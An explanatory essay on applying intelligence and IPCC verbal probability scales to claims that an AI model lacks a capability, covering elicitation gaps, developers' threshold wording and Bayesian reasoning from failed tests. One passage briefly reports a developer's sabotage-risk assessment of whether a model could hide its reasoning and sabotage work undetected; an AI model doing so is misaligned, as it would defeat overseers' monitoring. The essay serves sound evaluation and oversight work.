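# Verbal probability scales for claims that an AI model lacks a capability

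## Where verbal probability scales come from and why AI capability claims might need them

A verbal probability scale is a published list of words and phrases, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", with a numerical range for each. These words and phrases are called estimative terms. Likelihood is the judged probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. American and British intelligence agencies use these scales when they judge what another state is doing or will do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also uses one.

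People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models face a related problem when a model fails. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can reproduce the results of a research paper (such a promise sets a capability threshold). A tester gives the developer's new model, Model M, ten attempts, and it fails them all. A manager now has to decide whether Model M needs the safeguards. The test results don't establish that "Model M cannot reproduce the paper", but "Model M failed ten times" leaves the manager to guess how likely it is that the model has the capability. A statement such as "Model M is very unlikely to be able to reproduce the paper" would help more, provided that the manager and the tester understand "very unlikely" in roughly the same way. A negative capability claim is a statement that a model, or every model up to some date, cannot do a specified thing.

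An AI model can easily fail at a task it is able to do, because its performance depends heavily on how people set it up. Elicitation means bringing out the best a model can do, through methods such as better prompts, tools for running code, more computing power for each attempt, or further training on similar tasks. Model M might fail ten times because it ran out of time or lacked the software the paper relied on, then succeed next month once somebody fixes both problems. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. The tester can't measure this gap and correct for it, because measuring it would require the elicitation that the test lacked. A test therefore establishes only the minimum a model can do, not the maximum that the manager wants to know.

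Intelligence analysts have written claims that someone lacks a capability for decades. In the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran would be technically unable to make and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon until about 2015. They thought it could have enough enriched uranium by late 2009 at the earliest, but called that date "very unlikely" and considered some time between 2010 and 2015 more probable. They could not rule out that Iran might get a weapon, or the material for one, from abroad. Although a tester can rerun Model M and the analysts could not rerun Iran, both have to use patchy evidence about what another party has not yet done to judge what it is unable to do, and report that judgement to someone who must act on it.

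### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The American scale goes back to an embarrassment over a 1951 intelligence estimate. Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow, and US officials wanted to know whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade it. In *NIE-29* (1951), a draft of the estimate completed by February, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noted that Hungary and Bulgaria had built up their ground forces to 258,000 within six months. It concluded that the satellites could now attack successfully and called such an attack during 1951 "a serious possibility". Experts from across the intelligence agencies reviewed the draft, and the phrase remained in the estimate published in March.

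Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office that produced the estimate, described what followed in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the estimate was published, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest in between.

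This second discovery troubled Kent more than the first. The board had agreed on the wording but not on a judgement, and since this was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, he had to wonder whether the same thing had happened in the other twenty-eight. *NIE 29 1* (1951), a follow-up that found no new evidence of a Soviet decision, still used the phrase "serious possibility".

Kent began his diagnosis by distinguishing three kinds of statement. An analyst with an aerial photograph can report a 10,000-foot runway as near enough to fact. That the airfield is military is a judgement about something knowable that the analyst does not know for certain. Whether the other side will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because the other side may not have decided. The last two kinds also occur in claims about AI capabilities. A tester can use "unlikely" both for Model M reproducing the paper today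 and for any model doing so by the end of next year. The first claim concerns a fact about Model M on which the tester has too little evidence, while the second depends partly on choices that developers have yet to make.

With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent then tried to draw up a chart that matched words to odds. They started from eleven phrases and attached numbers afterwards, and soon saw that the evidence could not support eleven distinctions and that no reader would pick them up. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps:

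- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent spelled out a consequence that readers of negative claims tend to miss. If an analyst writes that Castro will almost certainly not try to shoot down an American spy plane, there remains an appreciable chance, perhaps 5%, that Castro will. He also saw that the lower half of the chart could mislead in the other direction. A 30% chance of something important is a good deal to worry about, and "improbable" makes it sound like much less. For a manager deciding on safeguards, a 30% chance that Model M has the capability may be reason enough to add them. (Kent was not perfectly tidy himself. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", at 30%, and elsewhere in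 the essay explained it as three to one against, which is 25%.)

Kent observed that it is possible for a three-legged horse to win a race, so he wanted to reserve "possible" for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds can't be estimated. He also wanted writers to use the word without modifiers. He objected to "serious possibility" because the adjective hinted at odds without committing anyone to them. Similarly, he complained that "apparently", "suggests" and "indicates" let writers offer a judgement without fully committing to it. In a footnote, he added that intelligence writers had long used "could" to mean both "possible" and "has the capability to". The word is just as ambiguous in AI testing, where "Model M could not reproduce the paper" can mean either that the model failed in ten attempts or that it lacks the ability.

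### The poets and the mathematicians

Kent never got his chart adopted. He blamed colleagues he called "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted that the label was not a compliment. The poets held that writing about speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and one told him that artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". They liked "may well" and "distinctly possible" for a flavour that a bare "may" lacks. Kent replied that this flavour was a hint of odds that the writer wanted to give but could not defend.

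The poets had a better argument, which was that readers can be poets too. A reader who takes in only the general drift will miss the distinction between "probable" and "almost certain", however carefully the writer chose between them. Kent wrote that he recognised the truth of this and deplored it, but that doesn't solve the problem, and neither does printing definitions at the back of a document.

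Kent made a stronger case about what happens when nobody imposes a common list. Military attachés graded reports on a numbered scale with "possibly true" in the middle. Photo-interpreters called a building's function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the alternatives, which was close to what Kent meant by "probable". Each group was careful, but they still could not understand one another's terms. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement over other expressions. AI developers would risk the same confusion if each defined "unlikely" in its own documents.

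*War and Chance* (Heard, 2019), a CIA officer's pseudonymous review of a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, concludes that the poets prevailed for the rest of the century.

### The reforms after the Iraq estimate

The failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction changed American practice. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but none of the weapons turned up after the invasion. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that the main judgements either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. Although the estimate contained many qualifiers and caveats, the committee concluded that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers.

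A page of limitations may not solve this problem for a tester, because caveats can show at length that doubt exists without showing how much. But the Iraq failure was not only a matter of vocabulary. A judgement that overstates its evidence still does so when its terms have numbers attached, and the reforms covered sources as well as wording. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes two changes at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates. The agencies that collect intelligence now had to formally review any of their sources that an estimate relied on, and each estimate included a box explaining its language.

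The 2007 estimate on Iran has such a box. It lists the terms in order, from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certainly", without numbers. It warns that "unlikely" and "remote" do not mean that an event will not happen. It reserves "might" and "may" for cases in which the analysts could not assess the likelihood at all, much as Kent had wanted for "possible".

A directive assigned numbers to the probability terms used in US intelligence. Congress called for standards of analytic tradecraft in its 2004 intelligence reform act, and the US Intelligence Community dates its own standards to 2007, with a revision in January 2015. The revised text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), is usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood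 must choose their words from one of two parallel rows of seven terms. The directive strongly discourages mixing the rows, and analysts who do so must note that the paired terms mean the same thing. Kent had dropped the idea of printing a glossary in the back of every estimate, but according to Heard, the practice was routine by 2019.

### The British yardstick and the IPCC's guidance notes

Britain developed a similar scale, known as the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence (2023), the assessment arm of the Ministry of Defence, traces the yardstick to its own work in the early 2000s, and the whole British intelligence assessment community now uses an updated version. The public came across it during the war in Ukraine, when Defence Intelligence posted assessments on Twitter that used phrases such as "realistic possibility". Kent would have objected to the adjective, but the British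 phrase refers to a defined range of probabilities, which "serious possibility" never did.

In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the agencies say they use words rather than percentages because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They drew on academic research to choose the yardstick's terms and ranges, so that these match what an average reader already takes the words to mean. The yardstick is also meant to discipline analysts, and the guidance discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

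Hundreds of scientists from different disciplines had to describe doubt in a single set of IPCC reports, and the early assessments had no common practice for doing so. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the panel's methods, only the working group on physical climate science used uncertainty language in the first assessment, and it kept close to the probabilistic statements familiar to modellers. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. Authors adapted it chapter by chapter, which made sense to them as scholars but did not help readers much. A four-page note in 2005 still let each working group choose among several approaches. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, then pressed for a common standard in an outside review.

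That came in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). They describe the ranges as having "fuzzy" boundaries, and they prefer a probability range or distribution to any of the words when the information allows it. Like Kent, they try to prevent evasion, in their case by not letting authors use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

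Interested parties have also bargained over which of the agreed terms to use. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* reports that at the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "dominant" because it was not on the list of calibrated terms, and argued that a share of "more than 50%" matched "likely" better than "very likely". The IPCC authors sometimes gave way and sometimes explained their wording and kept it. An AI developer facing expensive safeguards would also have reason to care which side of a boundary between terms a tester's judgement fell on.

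### The three scales as they stand

The table lists every term and its range, from least to most likely. Each row groups the terms that are in the same position on their lists, and their ranges often differ.

| ODNI, Directive 203 | UK government, yardstick | Mastrandrea and colleagues, IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
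| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10% to about 20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25% to about 35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55% to about 75% | Likely: 66–100% |
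| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80% to about 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| No further terms | No further terms | For occasional use: extremely unlikely, 0–5%; more likely than not, above 50% to 100%; extremely likely, 95–100% |

The American bands meet end to end and stop short of 0 and 100%. The British bands have gaps between them, which Defence Intelligence says are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The IPCC's bands mostly overlap, because every term except the middle one extends to 0 or 100%. If the tester puts the chance that Model M can reproduce the paper at 8%, that is "very unlikely" on the American scale. It is also "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, where "unlikely" would be correct but less informative. It falls between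 "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" on the British scale, so the tester has to choose between them.

All three remain current. The American standards were reapproved in June 2023, and Directive 203 still appears in ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. But in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that issuing a scale does not ensure that analysts use it. The British guidance dates from 24 March 2025. The IPCC used its 2010 note for both its fifth and sixth assessments and has agreed a 2026 workplan for the three main volumes of its seventh.

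All three systems also have a separate rating for confidence, based on how sound and stable the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. A British analyst can call an event highly unlikely and also report low confidence in that judgement.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The IPCC calls its vocabulary "calibrated language". In this sense, a word is calibrated once someone has published a probability range for it. Forecasters apply a much harder standard, calling their judgements calibrated when, for example, things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. From here on, "calibration" has the forecasters' meaning.

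A tester can use the terms as the American directive defines them and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a tester declares a hundred different models "very unlikely" to have some capability, which the directive defines as a 5 to 20% chance. If the tester is well calibrated, between five and twenty of those models should turn out to have it. If forty do, the tester was overconfident. If none do, the tester was underconfident, since the evidence justified a stronger term.

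According to *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a critical history of Kent's office, its estimates were often wrong and the experts Kent revered did poorly as forecasters. A single outcome rarely shows whose estimate was right. No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, which is compatible with both Kent's estimate of 65% and his most sceptical colleague's 20%. Measuring calibration requires many judgements, each definite enough to score.

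Defined words do help with scoring. Directive 203 notes that clear meaning allows others to assess a judgement's accuracy once the necessary information is in. "Very unlikely, 5 to 20%" can be assessed this way, whereas "serious possibility" could not. For Model M, however, the information will come in only if someone keeps trying to get it to reproduce a paper, and only if that person and the tester mean the same thing by reproducing a paper.

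## Stating exactly what the model is said to be unable to do

A tester and a manager can agree that "very unlikely" means 5 to 20% and still misunderstand each other about what is unlikely. The tester may mean that Model M would probably fail again under the same conditions, while the manager concludes that nobody could get it to reproduce the paper. A likelihood has to apply to a statement that is either true or false, and "Model M cannot reproduce the paper" could mean any of four such statements.

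### Four claims that "cannot" may make

| Claim | Applied to Model M | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Model M failed all ten attempts. | A grading or recording error that hid a success |
| Present capability | No elicitation available today would make Model M succeed. | Anyone getting it to succeed with methods that exist today |
| Threshold | Model M is below the developer's capability threshold. | Model M meeting the threshold's definition, whatever its test scores |
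| Forecast | No model will reproduce the paper before the end of next year. | Any developer's model reproducing it by then |

There is little need to attach a likelihood to a test result, because the tester already has the records, but the result does depend on how the tester counts. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), a critique by a writer who tracks developers' safety claims, gives an example from Google DeepMind. The company reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts at each task and got about 0.72.

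The claim about present capability is much broader, because it covers every setup (combination of elicitation methods) that anyone could build today. Let p(s) be the share of attempts in which Model M would succeed with setup s. Ten failures are evidence about p(s) for the setup that the tester used. The claim that Model M lacks the capability requires p(s) to be low for every available setup, so a single setup with a high p(s) refutes it. Stein-Perlman describes a case in which Meta concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the model's performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

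The claim also needs a definition of "available". A better prompt that a user thinks of next month should count against a claim about today, since anyone could have typed it today, but a software tool released next month should not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets the company's capability thresholds, allows for such later discoveries. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) says the framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

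Capability thresholds usually concern what people could do with a model, which makes them harder to define precisely than test scores. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which a model reaches if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Someone who knew every fact about the model would still have to decide how much assistance is significant.

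A model can do well on tests and still be below a threshold. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's model did not have dangerous cybersecurity capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests could not support it. A model might also fail every test and still be above the threshold, if the tests require it to work alone but a criminal using it would help whenever it got stuck.

A forecast covers models that nobody has built yet, and it can go out of date quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracks how often they complete software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. The best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025. A tester who wrote in 2023 that models could not reliably do hour-long tasks would have been right about the models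 of the time, but the statement would not have helped anyone planning for 2025.

### Probability for a fact that is already settled

An 8% chance that Model M can reproduce the paper can seem odd, because the model already exists and either some available setup would get it to do so or none would. People are used to hearing probabilities for future events such as rain.

The 8% describes the tester's evidence. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and covers it. Someone who hasn't looked should put the chance of heads at 50%, while someone who has peeked should say 0 or 100%. Two testers who know different things about Model M can likewise give different likelihoods, and each can revise theirs as more evidence comes in. Kent's military airfield example was a judgement of this kind.

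An imagined bet can give the number a definite meaning. A tester who puts the chance at 8% should value two tickets for the same prize equally. One pays if Model M turns out to have the capability, and the other pays if a ball drawn blindly from 100, 8 of them red, is red.

In AI testing, it is easy to confuse this number with a success rate, which is also a percentage. If Model M reproduces the paper in 8% of attempts, it has already shown that it can succeed, and a user would need about twelve or thirteen attempts on average if the attempts are independent. If instead there is an 8% chance that Model M can reproduce the paper reliably, it probably can't, and more attempts may not help. A manager needs to know which of these the tester means.

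### The wording in use

Developers make most of their public claims about capabilities in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, and in risk reports, which assess the dangers from a developer's models along with the safeguards against them. The phrases below come from these documents and from AISI. Some report observations, a few state likelihoods or confidence, and many are hard to classify.

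AISI reports that models in late 2023 could "almost never" complete the hour-long software tasks, with a success rate of less than 5%. This describes how often the models succeeded in AISI's tests, though it could be mistaken for a likelihood because "almost never" resembles the estimative term "almost no chance". AISI also warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast and accepts that it may underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

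OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models makes the threshold claim that the models do not reach Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for cybersecurity. It then reports the observation that two of the models "were unable to carry out" autonomous end-to-end attacks in testing. This result supports the threshold claim only as far as the elicitation was good, though readers will naturally take it as the reason for the claim.

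Developers do state plain likelihoods, but often about something other than capability. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work, Anthropic (2025) based its case on three claims about Claude Opus 4. It called the model "unlikely" to have stable dangerous goals, but gave no likelihood for the two capability claims, that the model "is unreliable" at highly complex tasks and "is not capable" of reliably hiding its reasoning during them. A likelihood would have suited these claims at least as well as the claim about goals, since Anthropic acknowledged that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of these abilities and thought that better prompting might noticeably improve the results.

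Anthropic said in the same report that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason to avoid a figure such as "3%", but a weaker reason to avoid a range. People who cannot agree on a number can use a verbal scale to give a range.

Risk ratings can also look like likelihoods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four dangers with phrases such as "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The manager of Model M needs to know about the capability alone, but these ratings also cover safeguards, so a developer can be sure that a model has a dangerous capability and still call the risk very low.

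Statements of confidence are hardly easier to interpret. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacked the capabilities to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection. One reader may take this to mean a likelihood of perhaps 70%, while another may take it as a comment on the quality of the evidence that leaves the likelihood open. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, which a model reaches if it can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty", which could mean a 2% or a 30% chance of being wrong.

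Many of the remaining phrases describe how far a model is from a threshold, which is different from how likely it is to be below it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic wrote in the September card that Mythos 5.1 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. A tester with a poor measuring method may place a model far below a threshold and still have a fair chance of being wrong, while one with an excellent method may be nearly certain that a model is just below it. Google DeepMind's wording about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Stein-Perlman quotes, is even harder to interpret, because a model that helped with most stages of making a weapon most of the time would still fit the description "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

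Flat verdicts such as "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" have the advantage of being either true or false, but they don't give a likelihood, and presumably they aren't meant to convey 100% certainty. The wording can also shift within a document. For example, the summary of Anthropic's September card states that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities" (CB-1 is a lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons). Later, the card says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and concludes from the test results that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it. Anthropic had chosen to treat the model as having the capability, which is a sound precaution, but someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had found that the model has it.

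### "Cannot rule out"

Ruling out a capability means judging that the probability the model has it is below some threshold too small to matter. A developer who "cannot rule out" a capability is therefore reporting only that the probability might be above that threshold. The phrase sets no upper limit, so if the threshold is 1%, it is as accurate for a 2% chance as for a 90% chance. Readers don't learn the lower limit either unless the developer states the threshold.

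Anthropic used the phrase in May 2025 to explain why it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included automated filters to block dangerous answers about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the company's CBRN threshold. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, and continued to investigate whether the model required it.

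Under Anthropic's policy, this conclusion was enough to require the stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained in its announcement that they apply if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The people deciding therefore don't have to settle whether the chance that the model has reached the threshold is 5% or 60%, because they would add the safeguards in either case. That is a reasonable way to handle a danger this serious, and it gives "cannot rule out" a proper use inside the company.

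Other readers, such as a health ministry choosing how much to spend on preparing for an engineered epidemic, would want to know which of the two numbers was closer. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave more detail but no odds. He said the company's modelling suggested that using the model to synthesise something like COVID "might be possible". Anthropic's announcement also recalled a "very real possibility" that models after Sonnet 3.7 would need stronger safeguards, and Kent's objection to "serious possibility" could also be made to this phrase. The company did use a strong estimative term about the safeguards, which it said would "almost certainly not be perfect".

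When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, the probability it leaves unstated can be high, as a 2026 case from OpenAI shows. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported that OpenAI now believed the model met the threshold. By then, experts had watched Astra discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and build working attacks from them.

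Anthropic's question about weapons has stayed open for much longer. CB-1 is similar to the threshold that Opus 4 might have reached, and Anthropic was still unsure about CB-1 fifteen months later, with a more capable model. "Cannot rule out" was accurate for both companies, but a reader in August 2026 could not have told from it that OpenAI would confirm the capability within four weeks.

In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI expressed a similar doubt by writing that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This wording rules out little besides near certainty that the model has the capability. It sounds more reassuring than "cannot rule out", but OpenAI also treated the model as if it had the capability.

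### What international assessments do

A shared scale would suit international assessments of AI, because the IPCC developed its own for similar work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and had more than 100 expert contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. No government could therefore insist on "likely" instead of "very likely", as Saudi Arabia's delegates did at the IPCC.

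In *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the experts' view that progress in AI up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost every outcome, and the summary gives no probabilities for them. The forecast is therefore almost impossible to prove wrong, which makes it useless for scoring, and a government cannot tell from it whether to prepare mainly for a plateau or an acceleration.

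The UN General Assembly created a separate body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to publish annual summaries of the research. The IPCC's guidance note applies only to its own authors, so the people who run AI assessments have to decide on a scale for them.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

A well-defined claim is still hard to judge if the reader can't see how the evidence supports it. Stein-Perlman reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025 and found that they mostly presented test results and a conclusion, with little explanation of how the results supported the conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models had not quite reached its threshold for biological threats, without explaining why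 or what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published scores from six multiple-choice tests for CBRN capabilities but did not compare them with human performance.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemistry and biology tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and likewise called for more transparency where reporting was limited. Samadi accepts that public documents have to be condensed, but asks that readers can still follow the steps from the task to the result, then to the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

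METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined one such chain of reasoning in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and development in important fields. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

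This option tied a word to a range, but the range was too wide for the purpose. People who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as people who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option for chances under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. METR also noted that five people had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it.

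METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It agreed largely because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. The conclusion was therefore probably correct, but Anthropic's report alone gave readers too little reason to believe it.

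Developers have answered some of these points. METR dropped two criticisms from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that showing a model had not reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also withheld details of the weapons scenarios behind the Opus 4 decision for fear of encouraging misuse, a concern that limits how fully any developer can explain a conclusion about weapons. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued in developers' defence that if benchmarks are poor guides to real-world usefulness, a developer may reasonably discount high scores. If so, low scores would also be poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

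Anthropic's September 2026 card partly addresses the complaint. It lists the weaknesses that Anthropic believes keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, including a lack of novel ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. For AI research, it says that Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI, and did not observe one. Because the card states this test rather than only a verdict, outsiders can dispute it.

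### The claim about Model M

The tester can now replace "Model M cannot reproduce the paper" with a claim definite enough to carry a likelihood:

> With any elicitation available today at up to $10,000 an attempt, Model M can reproduce a research paper's results from its text in at least half of attempts.

Several parts of this need fixing before anyone attaches a number to it.

- **Any elicitation available today** means all the prompts, tools and training methods that exist on the date of the statement, including combinations that nobody has tried.
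- **Up to $10,000 an attempt** limits everything spent on that attempt. The full cost of any further training counts towards it, so nobody can spread a million-dollar training run over a thousand attempts.
- **A research paper** is the one that the developer and the tester chose before the test to represent the developer's threshold.
- **Reproduce its results from its text** means that Model M receives the paper without the authors' code and matches the main results, within margins that the tester set in advance.
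- **At least half of attempts** refers to the success rate over many attempts with the same setup. An attempt may include many tries, provided that Model M chooses which answer to submit.

Some of these choices could reasonably have been different. AISI also uses a 50% success rate when it measures how long a cybersecurity task models can complete. But Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers could probably raise a 10% success rate considerably. If Model M could reproduce the paper in 40% of attempts at best, the claim above would be false, and the manager might still want the safeguards. A 50% threshold is too high for a capability that does its damage the first time it works. The spending limit also matters, because the claim doesn't cover what a government could achieve with $10 million.

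The claim is worded positively, so its likelihood is the chance that Model M has the capability. If the tester puts that at 8%, the chance that Model M lacks it is 92%. Finding one setup that works in at least half of a long run of attempts would show that the claim is true, but no practical amount of testing could show that it is false, because some setups will always remain untried. The tester has ten failures with a single setup. How much they lower the likelihood depends on how well that setup would have revealed the capability if Model M had it.

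## Getting from failed tests to a likelihood

Ordinary statistics can show how well Model M performs with the tester's own setup. Estimating what other setups might achieve takes judgement, and the final likelihood depends mostly on that judgement.

### Zero successes in ten attempts

Let p be Model M's success rate with the tester's setup. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The tester can ask how high p could be before ten failures became surprising, treating anything that would happen less than 5% of the time as a surprise. Setting (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 gives:

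> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A success rate above about 26% therefore fits the results badly. This figure is a one-sided 95% upper limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. A shortcut called the "rule of three" divides three by the number of attempts, which gives 30% here. It works well for samples of more than about 30, so the exact formula is better for ten attempts.

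The claim about Model M concerns a success rate of at least one half, which is well above both figures. A model that succeeded half the time would fail all ten attempts only 1 time in 1,024. If no other setup mattered, the tester could stop testing after these ten failures. Lower success rates are much harder to rule out, since a model that succeeded in 10% of attempts would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

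The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the chance that p is below 26%. The formula does not include how plausible each success rate was before the test. An eighteenth-century rule of Laplace's does give a probability, by treating all success rates as equally plausible at the start. After ten failures, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 in 12, or about 8%. But that figure applies only to another attempt with the same setup, and the manager wants to know whether any available setup would work.

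Both calculations also assume that the ten attempts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. If Model M carried its notes from one attempt to the next, or if all ten attempts ran while a server it needed was down, the evidence is closer to one failure than ten.

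### Adding the doubt about elicitation

Doctors have long had to interpret counts of zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when reviewers read that a drug caused no serious side effects, they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* includes a test's sensitivity (the share of real infections it picks up) when calculating whether a parasitic disease has become rare. The equivalent for Model M is the detection probability, the chance that the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

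The tester also needs a prior, meaning the likelihood that Model M had the capability as the tester judged it before seeing the results. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the prior is 30% and the detection probability is 70%, and imagine 1,000 models that looked just like Model M before testing:

- 300 of them have the capability. The test reveals it in 210 and misses it in 90.
- 700 of them lack the capability, and all 700 fail.

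That makes 790 models with ten failures, of which 90 have the capability. The likelihood that Model M is one of the 90 is 90/790, or about 11%. Writing D for the detection probability, the general formula is:

> likelihood after failure = prior × (1 − D) / [prior × (1 − D) + (1 − prior)]

With a detection probability of 40%, the test would miss 180 of the 300 capable models, and the likelihood would be 180/880, or about 20%.

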